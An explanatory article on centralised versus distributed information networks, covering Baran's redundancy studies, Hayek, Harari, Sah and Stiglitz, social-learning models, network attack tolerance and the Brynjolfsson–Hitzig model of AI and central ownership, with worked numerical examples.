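# Centralised and distributed information networks, and whether AI concentrates control of information in a few hubs

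## What centralised and distributed information networks are

An information network is a group of people, organisations or machines that exchange messages and act on them. Examples include governments, firms, markets, churches and telephone systems. In a centralised network, members are linked mainly to one hub, a member through which most of the others' information or decisions pass. In a distributed network, members have several links to one another and none is indispensable. Engineers use the distinction to work out what will still function after a breakdown. Economists and historians have used it to explain why some economies and states made better decisions than others. It has come up again in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because one old objection to central control is that a few people at the centre can take in only a limited amount of information, and a machine can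 take in much more.

### Stars, hubs and meshes

Much of the engineering vocabulary goes back to Paul Baran, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that carried out studies for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. He had already briefed Air Force audiences on his answer in the summer of 1961.

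He started from two basic shapes. In a star, every station links only to one central station. In a mesh, which he also called a grid or a distributed network, each station links to several neighbours, so a message can take many routes. Real systems mixed the two, often as a set of small stars whose centres belonged to a larger star. Engineers sometimes called this network of several hubs "decentralized" because it did not always rely on a single point. According to ibiblio's online history *Internet Pioneers*, each member of such a network still depends on its own hub and the line to it.

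Ten people can be connected through a switchboard outside the group with ten links, one for each person. Connecting every person directly to every other takes 45 links, because each person needs nine lines and each line serves two people (10 × 9 / 2 = 45). In general, n members need n links to an outside hub, or n(n − 1)/2 links for full pairwise contact. The gap grows quickly, and a hundred members need 100 links with a hub but 4,950 without one. Needing fewer links is the usual argument for a hub, and it is a good one, because links such as cables cost money and links such as meetings take time.

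The star's drawback is that if the switchboard fails, none of the 45 possible pairs can speak. If one of the ten people drops out instead, the remaining 36 pairs can still reach each other. With 45 direct lines, no member's loss is worse than another's, because 36 pairs can still speak no matter who drops out. A broken line does little harm there either, because the two people at its ends can pass messages through any of the other eight, whereas in the star a broken line cuts someone off.

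The network can get most of this protection with far fewer than 45 lines. If the ten people are arranged in a circle and each has a line to the two nearest people on each side, there are only 20 lines. Any three people can then drop out, and the rest can still reach each other, directly or through others.

Baran found much the same on a larger scale. He measured redundancy as a multiple of the smallest number of links that would join all the stations, so a network with twice that number had a redundancy level of two. He then simulated attacks on an array of 324 stations, 18 by 18, and counted the share of stations that survived and could still reach the largest surviving group. Smaller groups cut off from it counted as destroyed, which made the test strict. He focused on the further loss from broken communications, since no wiring can save a station that a bomb has hit. With about three times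 the minimum number of links, that further loss was negligible even under very heavy attack. Beyond three or four times the minimum, extra links helped little. A network held up until the attack reached a certain level, then quickly broke into disconnected pieces.

Baran also found that links that were out of service half the time did the network little harm, provided that the stations worked. Redundancy gave its full benefit only when stations could choose a route after the damage had happened. When he gave each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, even slightly unreliable stations or links caused a marked loss of communication. His other simulations indicated that stations could route messages efficiently by local rules, with no central control point. All this assumed what he called perfect switching, in which a message finds any path that still exists, and he treated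 the results as an upper limit on what a real mesh could do.

Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, noted that reliability rises exponentially as elements are added, provided that each fails more or less independently of the others. If each backup fails one time in ten, three independent backups all fail together one time in a thousand. But if the same fault brings down all three, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third add no reliability. Mistakes that tend to occur together are called correlated errors, and they can undermine a committee or a panel of experts as easily as a telephone network.

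A network does not stay a mesh just because its designers wanted one. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* reports a well-known test that removed points from a map of the Internet and measured the network's diameter, the average number of steps on the shortest route between two points. Removing a random 2.5 per cent of the points, several times the ordinary failure rate of Internet routers, left the diameter unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it, and at about 3 per cent the network broke into fragments.

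 The Internet had grown hubs of its own, and it was robust against accidents and fragile against anyone who knew where to aim.

### Four things that can be central or distributed

A telephone network only carries messages, but people in a state or a firm also have to interpret them. There, at least four activities can happen at the centre or away from it: storing information, processing it, making decisions, and checking decisions and getting them reversed.

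Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, distinguish where information resides from where computation takes place. They observe that information almost always starts out scattered through a population, while computation can range from fully centralised to fully distributed. In a national election, each voter knows their own preference, and one commission collects and counts the votes. An auction works the same way, with an auctioneer in place of the commission. In an idealised free market, no central body does the computation, and prices emerge from many separate trades. Armies fall in between, because reports go up through layers of command, each layer decides some matters itself, and orders come back down.

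The election also shows why deciding should be distinguished from checking. The voters decide under a rule fixed beforehand, although the commission counts the votes. Where party observers watch the count and a court can order a recount, many people share the power to check the commission. If a ruler removed only the observers and the court, the information would still be scattered, the count would still be central and the voters would still have the formal right to decide, but the result would mean very little.

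Software engineers have run into a similar confusion. In *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, an essay reprinted by FEE, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes three properties of a system: how many physical computers it has, how many people or organisations control them, and whether it appears to users as a single thing. He regards these as largely independent. A company may run its service on thousands of machines in a dozen countries, so that no fire or power cut can stop it, and still have sole control of them.

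### Hayek on local knowledge

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to the people who have the relevant information came out of a dispute about socialist planning. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) date the dispute to 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not calculate how best to use a society's resources. In the 1930s Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising them when stocks ran low and lowering them when goods piled up.

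Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that much of this debate had missed the difficulty, which is that no single mind ever has all the relevant facts. If one did, he granted, the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. He accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought it could not command local knowledge, which is what people on the spot know about particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include knowing of a machine that is not in full use, knowing of a surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption in supply, and the knowledge a shipper uses to earn his living by filling half-empty tramp steamers.

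These people could not simply report what they know to a central authority, partly because reporting removes detail. The authority works from statistics, which combine items that differ in location, quality and other ways, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Timing also matters. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and much useful knowledge concerns an opportunity that will soon be gone. He concluded that the decision must rest with the "man on the spot".

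That person has the opposite problem, because he knows little beyond his own surroundings. Hayek's solution was the price system. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes more expensive. Its users do not need to know which happened, or where; they see the higher price and use less. Some turn to substitutes, whose prices then move too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. No member has to see the whole market, because each one's limited view overlaps with others', much as the ten people in the circle could all reach one another with 20 lines.

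Hayek offered no measurements, and he conceded that such adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid. He also allowed that a single mind with all the dispersed information might conceivably reach the same solution. His argument therefore depends on whether people can pass their local knowledge to a central planner. In 1945 they had to pass it on as statistics. Later versions of the argument depend on whether people can now codify more of it as data, text or the parameters of an AI model. In the essay, Hayek discusses how to use knowledge well but says almost nothing about who could overrule a bad planner.

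### Harari on dictatorship and democracy

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, has extended the contrast from economics to politics. In an interview with National Geographic (2018), he described the twentieth-century struggle between democracies and dictatorships as one between two systems for processing information, as well as between two sets of ethical ideas. *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, develops the idea at length, and *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, gives short definitions. A dictatorship is a centralised network, in which information must flow to one hub that makes the decisions and sends out the orders. A democracy is a distributed network. In the United States, a lot of information flows to Washington, but companies, voluntary associations and private individuals make most decisions without the government's permission,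 and much of what they tell each other never passes through it.

Harari adds an element that Hayek's essay left out, self-correction. He argues that democracies keep strong self-correcting mechanisms, which are institutions that find and repair a network's own errors. Examples include courts, a free press, peer review and elections, which let people take back power after a limited term. He thinks elections are not enough on their own, because dictators commonly hold them and win by enormous margins through their existing control of the courts and the media. In *Nexus* he also observes that strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise a network from within, and that the Catholic Church, whose mechanisms were weak, has been perhaps the most successful institution in history.

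Harari's two types work best as extremes. A dictatorship in his sense is central in all four respects, and actual states are more mixed. Harari says the Soviet Union failed because officials at the centre could not process so much information fast enough and because nothing corrected their mistakes. Those are separate faults, and Hayek's argument adds a third, that the knowledge that mattered never reached the officials. One contest between two countries that differed in many other ways cannot show how much each fault contributed. The difference matters because more processing capacity would not remedy all three. Processing capacity is the amount of information a decision-maker can take in and act on in one round of decisions. A machine with far more of it would remedy the officials' slowness, but it would not by itself bring in what nobody had reported, and it would not give anyone the power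 to overrule the centre.

### Three questions about AI

Arguments about AI and central control often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question, about efficiency, is whether a centre equipped with AI can gather and process enough information to decide as well as people on the spot, or better. Harari discusses the hypothesis that AI favours the centre in this way and reports objections to it.

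Another worry is that AI could weaken checks on those in power. A government or company might make better decisions with AI but become harder to correct when it is wrong, or harder to remove. Greater efficiency would not resolve this worry and might make it worse, because people have less reason to demand a say over a system that usually works.

Another question is who provides the AI and how many separate providers there are. In the same interview, Harari's questioner quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as saying of the Internet that anyone can build a website but there is only one Google. AI could follow that pattern. Thousands of firms, newspapers and ministries might each make their own decisions but all consult the same model, and Baran's condition about independent failures would then apply to them.

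## How each kind of network makes and corrects errors

Baran's stations either worked or failed, but people and offices can also function normally and still be wrong, and a network transmits their mistakes as accurately as it transmits the truth. The harm a mistake does depends largely on who else examines the question and whether they judge it for themselves. Economists have studied this with small models, and psychologists with experiments on groups whose members could each talk only to certain others.

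### Two reviewers, two ways to arrange them

People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how these two kinds of mistake add up when several people share the judging.

In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a lower bureau reviews each project and sends the ones it approves to a higher bureau, which must also approve them before they go ahead. In what they call a polyarchy, a project rejected by one firm can go to a second, independent firm, so it needs only one approval. They had in mind a bureaucratic economy and a market economy, though they thought the analysis also applied inside large companies.

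Suppose two reviewers each independently pass 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. In a hierarchy, where both must approve a project, 64 per cent of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 per cent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) get through, so the hierarchy rejects 36 per cent of good projects. In a polyarchy, where either reviewer can approve a project, it fails only if both reject it. That happens to 4 per cent of good projects (0.2 × 0.2) and 49 per cent of bad ones (0.7 × 0.7), so 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones get through.

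The table applies these rates to 100 good projects, which each gain a pound, and 100 bad projects, which each lose a pound. The last row adds a third reviewer and a majority vote.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Both of two must agree | 64 | 9 | 55 |
| Either of two is enough | 96 | 51 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 90 | 22 | 68 |

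With two reviewers, the hierarchy does better in this example. The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree, in which case the hierarchy rejects the project and the polyarchy accepts it. The reviewers disagree on 32 good projects and 42 bad ones, and accepting all of them loses £10. Sah and Stiglitz show that when good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy does better only if a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. Here, a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a good project and a 30 per cent chance of accepting a bad one.

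Different stakes can reverse the result. The polyarchy does better once a good project gains more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses (42 divided by 32), or if good projects outnumber bad ones by that ratio. An author whose book could sell a million copies benefits from having many publishers to try, because each rejection does her little harm and one acceptance is enough. For a proposal to restart a damaged nuclear reactor, it is better to have several people who can each reject it.

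All this assumes that reviewers are equally strict in both systems, and they may not be. In a hierarchy, the lower bureau knows that someone will check what it approves, and the higher bureau knows that someone has already screened the projects it receives. With the numbers above, 73 per cent of the projects that reach the higher bureau are good. In a polyarchy, no one checks what a firm approves, and the projects it reviews include the other firm's rejects. If it cannot tell those from new projects, only about 41 per cent of the projects it reviews are good.

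When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, the firms in the polyarchy were therefore stricter than the bureaus. In one worked case with equal stakes, the polyarchy earned more than the hierarchy whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. This nearly reverses the result with fixed standards, where a worse pool counted against the polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz remark that this favours the polyarchy if bad ideas usually outnumber good ones. The case relies on a particular assumption about how reviewers' errors are spread, so it only weakly supports markets in general. But it shows that a table like the one above can mislead once reviewers know which system they are in.

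They also found that the rule for deciding matters more than the organisation chart. A hierarchy in which projects go ahead unless both bureaus object makes the same choices as a polyarchy in which either firm can accept. Independent bodies that each hold a veto make the same choices as a strict hierarchy. When both chambers of a parliament must pass a bill, they share power but screen bills much as two bureaus would, stopping more bad laws and losing more good ones than if either could pass it alone. In practice, a firm can go ahead without telling anyone, while a body that uses its veto has to inform the others.

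### Pooling many judgments

The majority of three beats both two-reviewer rules in the table, but it takes 600 reviews if all three read everything, compared with 310 in the hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the gain from more evaluation against its cost to find the best committee size and how many members should have to agree.

If adding judges requires no extra resources, more are better under certain conditions. The classic result is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which assumes that a question has two possible answers and that each judge independently has the same chance, better than half, of being right. A majority of an odd number of judges is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority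 of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

If all 101 judges copy one judge, the group is right 60 per cent of the time. Its vote is also unanimous, so it looks more convincing than the typical split of about 61 to 40 among independent judges. If the judges all rely on the same newspaper report for half of the questions, and the report is right 60 per cent of the time, the group's overall accuracy falls from 98 to about 79 per cent. The same arithmetic would apply to judges who all consulted one AI model.

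Averaging numerical estimates works under similar conditions. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the usual statistical account assumes that people's errors are unrelated or tend to cancel, and that people are right on average. If everyone underestimates the cost of a bridge, asking more people makes the average more precise, but it will still be too low.

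All of this is possible in a network with a hub. An election commission is a hub, but if it counts honestly, the result is as accurate as the voters, because the commission only adds up their judgments. A hub can distort people's judgments when it has its own opinion and everyone else listens to it.

### When one opinion counts for too much

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when a large group can reach the truth by talking, even though people rarely weigh everyone's opinions equally. In their model, each person starts with an independent estimate that is right on average but has random error. In every round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of those held by the people they listen to, usually including themselves. This way of modelling discussion goes back to Morris DeGroot (1974).

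If information can get from anyone to anyone else, and the opinions do not simply swap back and forth for ever, everyone ends up with the same figure. That figure is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the weight on a person's starting estimate measures that person's influence. Influence comes from being heard by influential people. If T(i, j) is the weight that person i puts on person j, and s(i) is the influence of person i, then

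s(j) = the sum over all i of T(i, j) × s(i).

Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its final figure converges on the truth as the society grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, that share of their private error remains in the result however many people join.

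Suppose a network has 100 members and a hub. Each member places half their trust in the hub and half in themselves, while the hub places half in itself and spreads the rest evenly over the members. The hub's influence, h, is then half its own influence plus half the members' combined influence, or h = ½h + ½(1 − h). So h is one half, and the 100 members share the other half. If an ox weighs 500 kilograms, and the members' guesses average 500 but the hub guesses 600, everyone eventually agrees on 550.

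The typical error of the group's final figure is then about 50% of one person's. If all 101 people had equal influence, it would be about 10%. In a group of 10,000, it would still be 50% with a hub, but would fall to 1% with equal influence.

As Golub and Jackson explain, the hub's share of influence depends on the attention it receives relative to the attention it gives. If each member puts only 1 per cent of their weight on the hub, and the hub puts only 1 per cent on the members, the hub still ends up with half the influence, though agreement takes much longer. If the hub instead puts 99 per cent on the members, its influence is only 1 per cent.

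Someone can also be a hub with few direct listeners. In another of their examples, people stand in a line, and each gives 90 per cent of their weight to the view of the person in front and 10 per cent to the view of the person behind. The first person gives 90 per cent to her own view. Only one other person listens to her directly, so counting links would not identify her as a hub. Yet in a long line she has about 89 per cent of the influence, because the second person repeats her view to the third, who repeats it to the fourth.

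Quick agreement is not evidence that a group is right. If everyone follows one person, they agree at once on that person's guess. If everyone gives every guess equal weight, they also agree at once, but on a very good answer. If people give most of the weight to their own guesses and spread the rest evenly among the others, they reach the same good answer slowly.

People in the model are simpler than real people, because they never notice that they are hearing the same information twice and never stop trusting someone who is often wrong. The model also assumes that no one starts with much better information than the rest. If the hub does, listening to it makes sense. In the example with 100 members, the hub network does better than equal influence when the hub's typical error is less than about a sixth of a member's. If it is a tenth, the group's error is about 0.07, compared with about 0.10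 under equal influence. So the usual advice to trust the expert is right if the expert is accurate enough, but the group may have no independent way to check that.

The quality of the hub may also change when someone new takes over. Using a separate model, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people can appoint them. A very able person at the centre does a lot of good by choosing able managers, and a poor one would presumably do harm by choosing poor ones.

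*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that the result agrees with two other lines of work in which more equal societies also pool information better. But equality may not be enough if most people start with no information. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* extends DeGroot's model to that case, where influence goes roughly to the people from whom many others first hear the news. According to a 2016 draft of the paper, a society that would be wise if everyone began with some evidence may use only a fraction of its evidence when most people begin with none.

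### Wheels and circles in the laboratory

In the models, every member follows a fixed rule. Harold Leavitt, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied real people in networks of different shapes in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949). In his experiment, 100 undergraduates worked in 20 groups of five. The members of each group sat round a table, separated by partitions, and could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. Leavitt could create any communication pattern by blocking some of the slots.

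He gave each person a card with five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it. A trial ended when all five people had flipped a switch to show their answer. Each group did 15 trials.

In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth at the centre, who could write to all of them. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours, and nobody was central. Leavitt also tested a chain and a Y shape, with five groups in each of the four patterns.

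The wheel groups organised themselves by the fourth or fifth problem. The outer four people sent their information to the central person, who worked out the answer and sent it back. Each wheel group solved at least one problem with eight notes, the fewest possible for five people. The circle groups averaged 19.6 notes on the correct trials in which they used the fewest. On each group's fastest correct trial, the wheel took 32 seconds on average and the circle 50, though Leavitt thought that times varied too much to test speed in general properly.

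In theory, no pattern was faster than the circle. If neighbours exchanged notes at the right moments, everyone could have the answer after three rounds of writing. But this took coordination, and the circle groups never settled on a way of working. Most members said they just kept sending notes until they received the answer or could work it out. Baran's simulated stations did well without a centre because they had a good rule for passing messages on, whereas these students had to invent one.

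The circle groups also made more mistakes, averaging 16.6 wrong switches per group over the 15 problems, against 9.8 for the wheel groups. These averages understate the difference, because one wheel group made 34 of the wheel's 49 errors. Its central person mistook the notes he was getting for answers, flipped his own switch accordingly and passed the "answers" on to everyone else. The confusion took several trials to clear up. Over the last eight problems, the wheel groups averaged 0.6 errors and the circle groups 7.6.

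Leavitt thought it significant that the circle groups corrected 61 per cent of their errors before the trial ended, which he wrote was a higher share than in any other pattern. But by his own averages, the wheel groups corrected 78 per cent, leaving 2.2 of 9.8 errors uncorrected, while the circle groups left 6.4. The muddled group strongly affects the wheel's correction rate too, so the experiment is poor evidence of which pattern corrects errors better.

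The circle's members nevertheless enjoyed the work more than most members of the wheel, where only the person in the middle was satisfied. Twenty-three wheel members thought their group had a leader, and all of them named the person in the middle. The circle's members named people in every position or named nobody.

The task suited the wheel because every card was correct, so no one had to judge whether a report was reliable, and because one person could easily take in the contents of five cards. The experiment therefore tests how well a group collects facts. It provides little evidence about how a group weighs doubtful reports, or how a centre copes when it receives more than it can read.

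*Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes a study by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) that is closer to Golub and Jackson's question. It tested how people revise numerical estimates when they can see those of others. Decentralised groups became more accurate over time. In centralised groups, where central individuals had a disproportionate effect on the estimate, error was more likely to grow.

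That fits the model, but other experiments on social influence have had conflicting results. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites some work in which seeing other people's estimates improved accuracy, and other work in which it produced bias and herding. As the title implies, people's initial estimates matter. This is plausibly true of hubs too, since a hub whose first guess is better than the group's average would pull the others in the right direction.

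### Copying and settling too early

A network without a hub can still make serious errors if people see each other's conclusions but not the reasons for them. Suppose people decide one after another whether a rumour is true. Each has some private evidence that points the right way 60 per cent of the time, and each knows what everyone before them decided. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people follow their own.

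If the first two people both believe the rumour, the third has good reason to believe it even if her own evidence is against it, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have believed it whatever her own evidence, so he is in the same position as she was. Everyone after that believes it too, and their belief rests on the evidence of two people. Economists call this an information cascade.

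The first two people are both right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two people start afresh. Eventually a cascade starts, and it is wrong about 31 per cent of the time (16 divided by 52, the percentage of pairs that agree). If 101 people, each with equally reliable evidence of their own, voted privately, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

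Everyone in the line is acting sensibly, given what they know. Real crowds also face social pressure, and *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who follow others because they think others know better from people who are uncomfortable going against the crowd. In both cases, a popular choice attracts more followers, even when it is the worse one. The paper's results also suggest that when people mainly see those near them, parts of a crowd can be wrong while the crowd as a whole is still wise. For example, people in one village may believe a false rumour while those in the next, who never heard it, work out the truth.

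Fewer links can sometimes make a group more reliable. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) argued that scientists may settle on an answer too early if they all hear about each other's results.

In a made-up example, ten hospitals are trying a new treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients, while the old one is known to cure half. Each hospital tries it on ten patients, then drops it if fewer than half of all the patients it has heard about recovered. If every hospital hears from every other, they all look at the same 100 patients, and there is about a 1.7 per cent chance that fewer than 50 of them recover. In that case all ten hospitals drop the better treatment at once, and because no one is using it any more, they get no new results that could reveal the mistake.

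If the hospitals are instead arranged in a circle, each hears only from its two neighbours and judges by 30 patients. Any one hospital is much more likely to be misled, with a chance of about 9.7 per cent. But all ten will drop the treatment together only if every set of three neighbours has at most 14 recoveries among its 30 patients. That requires 46 recoveries or fewer among all 100 patients, and the chance of this is only about 0.3 per cent. In almost every case at least one hospital carries on, and its results can lead some of its neighbours to change their minds. More patients get the worse treatment in the meantime, however.

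*Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. Densely linked groups did well at first on a complex problem, but good solutions spread so fast that people stopped exploring alternatives.

The effect of a network's density depends on how people learn. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), density makes no difference to the final accuracy of large groups whose members keep averaging each other's opinions. But when people form their opinions one after another and take earlier opinions at face value, the first few have too much influence, and density can substantially change the chance that the group reaches the right answer.

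*Networks* (2016), a survey by economists, points out that when people mix mostly with others like themselves, and so have few links to other groups, they may agree quickly within their group while opinions move slowly between groups. It also describes a failure that no arrangement of links would prevent. When trying a new product is costly and everyone can learn from those who try it, too few people may try it for anyone to find out whether it is good.

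### Losing members by accident and by design

In the networks described so far, every member stays. But members can die, resign, go bankrupt or lose their connection, and the effect on the network depends on whether they are lost at random or an enemy chooses which ones to remove.

The Internet is robust against accidents but fragile against attacks on its hubs because it is so unevenly linked, according to *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one, links joined points at random, so most points had about the same number of links. The other grew point by point, and newcomers were more likely to link to points that already had many links, so hubs formed without anyone planning them. In smaller versions with 130 points each, the five best-connected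 points linked directly to 27 per cent of the points in the even network and more than 60 per cent in the one with hubs.

When the researchers removed 5 per cent of the points at random from the network with hubs, the average route between points did not get longer, because nearly all the lost points had only a few links. When they removed the best-connected 5 per cent instead, the average route doubled in length. In the network with evenly spread links, it hardly mattered which points they removed. That network broke into fragments after losing about 28 per cent of its points, while the network with hubs broke up after losing about 18 per cent when the researchers removed the hubs first. A sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages broke up after losing the best-connected 6.7 per cent.

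Food webs, the networks of which species eat which, show the same pattern. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports that they hold together until about 95 per cent of their species have been removed at random, but break up at about 20 per cent if the best-connected species are removed first.

These tests only delete points, but in a human network an enemy may prefer to keep the hub running and take it over. People notice when they lose their only newspaper, but if someone buys it and prints falsehoods, they may go on trusting it. In the example with 100 members, a hub that is wrong by 100 kilograms moves everybody's estimate by 50 kilograms.

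### Which errors each structure catches

A hub that must approve every decision catches bad proposals from below. It can also cancel out scattered errors of judgment if it collects many independent opinions and gives none too much weight. It does not catch its own mistakes, and members with no other source of information may not notice them. In Leavitt's muddled group, the four outer members could not write to each other to compare what the central person had told them. It is also hard for a hub to learn that it rejected a good idea, because nobody else was free to try it. If the hub is a ruler who punishes bad news, reports that would correct him may not reach him.

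When members of a network can act separately, one can adopt a good idea that another has wrongly rejected, but more bad ideas also get through. If a bad idea fails at one firm or hospital, the others can learn from it, provided that they hear about it and it does not ruin them all. Separate members also catch each other's random errors, but only if they form their judgments before hearing everyone else's. They do not catch errors that they all share, and a cascade can turn one person's mistake into a shared one within a few steps.

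Most real organisations mix hierarchy and polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz point out that large firms in a market are hierarchies inside and a polyarchy among themselves, so a manager can stop a bad project within the firm, and a rival can pick up a good one that the manager rejected. A good project loses that second chance if the rivals merge or all send their projects to the same reviewer.

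## The case that AI makes central control more efficient

A hub can use only the information it has time to read. The student at the centre of Leavitt's wheel had five cards to handle, while a planning ministry has to keep up with a whole economy. The argument that AI favours central control begins with this limit. Harari presented the argument to a wide audience in 2018, and in 2025 two economists built a mathematical model of when central control would outperform distributed control.

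### Harari on pooled data

Harari (2018) argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place and so may overcome the slowness he partly blames for the Soviet Union's failure.

He went further, arguing that a central store of data might even be an advantage, because machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in examples, works better with more examples. A government that disregarded privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial information on a million. If it also ordered its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records, it would gain a large lead in genetics and medical research. The desire to concentrate information and power in one place, once the main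 handicap of authoritarian governments, might become their decisive advantage.

A bigger central database helps most with rare cases. If a genetic variant occurs in one person in a million, a database of a million people contains about one carrier, and a database of a billion contains about a thousand. But if a medicine harms one patient in a hundred, records of a million patients who took it are enough to estimate that rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a doctor would learn little more from a billion.

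Organisations can also pool data without centralising decisions. A hundred hospitals can send records to one database and still treat patients as they see fit, and a democracy can run a national medical register. An authoritarian government can make the register more complete by compelling participation, but a more complete register is not a reason for the government to choose the treatments.

Harari's essay has a better argument for central decisions in a passage about cars. Two human drivers who reach a junction at the same time may misunderstand each other and collide. If a single algorithm drives both cars, such a misunderstanding is almost impossible. The advantage comes from having one system direct things that affect one another, and it would exist even if the algorithm had no information about anyone else.

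In *Nexus*, Harari again holds that an excess of data, which used to make a centre inefficient, now gives it more chances to find patterns, and that this could produce an efficient totalitarian regime. The 2018 essay had mentioned blockchains, records that many computers keep jointly, as a possible counterweight. *Nexus* points out that a government could control a blockchain if it controlled most of the users. But when his interviewer asked what AI does to the two kinds of network, Harari answered that we do not know yet, and called the advantage for dictatorships "one prominent hypothesis". He said the lack of self-correction was one weakness in the hypothesis. He also saw a sign of the same tendency in capitalist societies, where a single giant company has taken over one field after another.

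### A headquarters and two managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives conditions, not covered so far, under which the gain from central direction outweighs what the centre loses by taking over. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig is at the Harvard Society of Fellows. They wrote the paper for a conference volume on transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.

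Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each café comes with an asset, such as its premises and ovens. Headquarters owns both cafés under central ownership, while each manager owns her own under local ownership. Both managers deal with headquarters in either case, so the network is always a star, and the two arrangements differ only in who has the right to decide about the cafés.

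Ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. According to Social Science Space, the economist Oliver Hart's basic idea was that no contract can anticipate every relevant contingency, so deciding who has control becomes a powerful tool for creating incentives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their framework from Hart's papers with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and John Moore in 1990.

The model has three stages. First, the parties agree on who will own what. Each then invests time or money in ways that no contract can specify, such as learning to cook the food a neighbourhood likes. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds. A manager bears the whole cost of her own effort but shares what it earns, so she tends to do too little. The better form of ownership leaves the larger surplus after everyone's costs.

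They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951. The amount a party adds by joining the business depends on who has already joined, so each party receives the average of what it would add across every possible order of joining.

Three parties can arrive in six orders. In two of them, a given manager comes last, and her effort adds to a complete business. In one, she comes just after headquarters and before the other manager. In the remaining three, she comes before headquarters. The model does not let two managers form a business without headquarters, so in those three her effort counts only for what she could do alone. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore

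- one third of what it adds to the whole business, plus
- one sixth of what it adds when only she and headquarters take part, plus
- one half of what it adds when she works alone.

All the parties in the model end up cooperating, but the incomplete groups matter because each party's share depends on what they could do if the others refused. Ownership changes what they could do, since a manager who owns no café can do nothing alone.

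Two numbers describe how the business works. The first is the coordination multiplier, λ. An extra hour of effort is worth λ times as much when one group directs both cafés as when it directs only one. If there is nothing to coordinate, λ is 1. The second is local autonomy, α, which lies between 0 and 1. When a manager has her own café and the help of headquarters, her effort has a certain value, and α is the share of that value she could achieve without headquarters.

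Suppose a day spent learning local tastes adds £600 when a manager works with headquarters and has only her own café. With λ at 1.5 and α at 0.2, the day adds £900 with both cafés and £120 if she works alone. If she owns her café, she gets £460: £300 (a third of 900), £100 (a sixth of 600) and £60 (half of 120). If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses the £60, but the £100 rises to £150 (a sixth of 900) because headquarters brings both cafés even when the other manager is absent. She then gets £450, so she has slightly more reason to make the effort as an owner.

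With λ at 1.8, the day adds £1,080 with both cafés. She then gets £520 as an owner and £540 under central ownership. The balance tips at 1.6. In general, a manager has more reason to invest under central ownership when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if this condition holds, everyone invests more and central ownership produces the larger surplus. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with λ at 1.5, the managers invest a little less under central ownership and headquarters invests more, so the result depends on whose investment is worth more. If a manager can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough for central ownership to produce the larger surplus.

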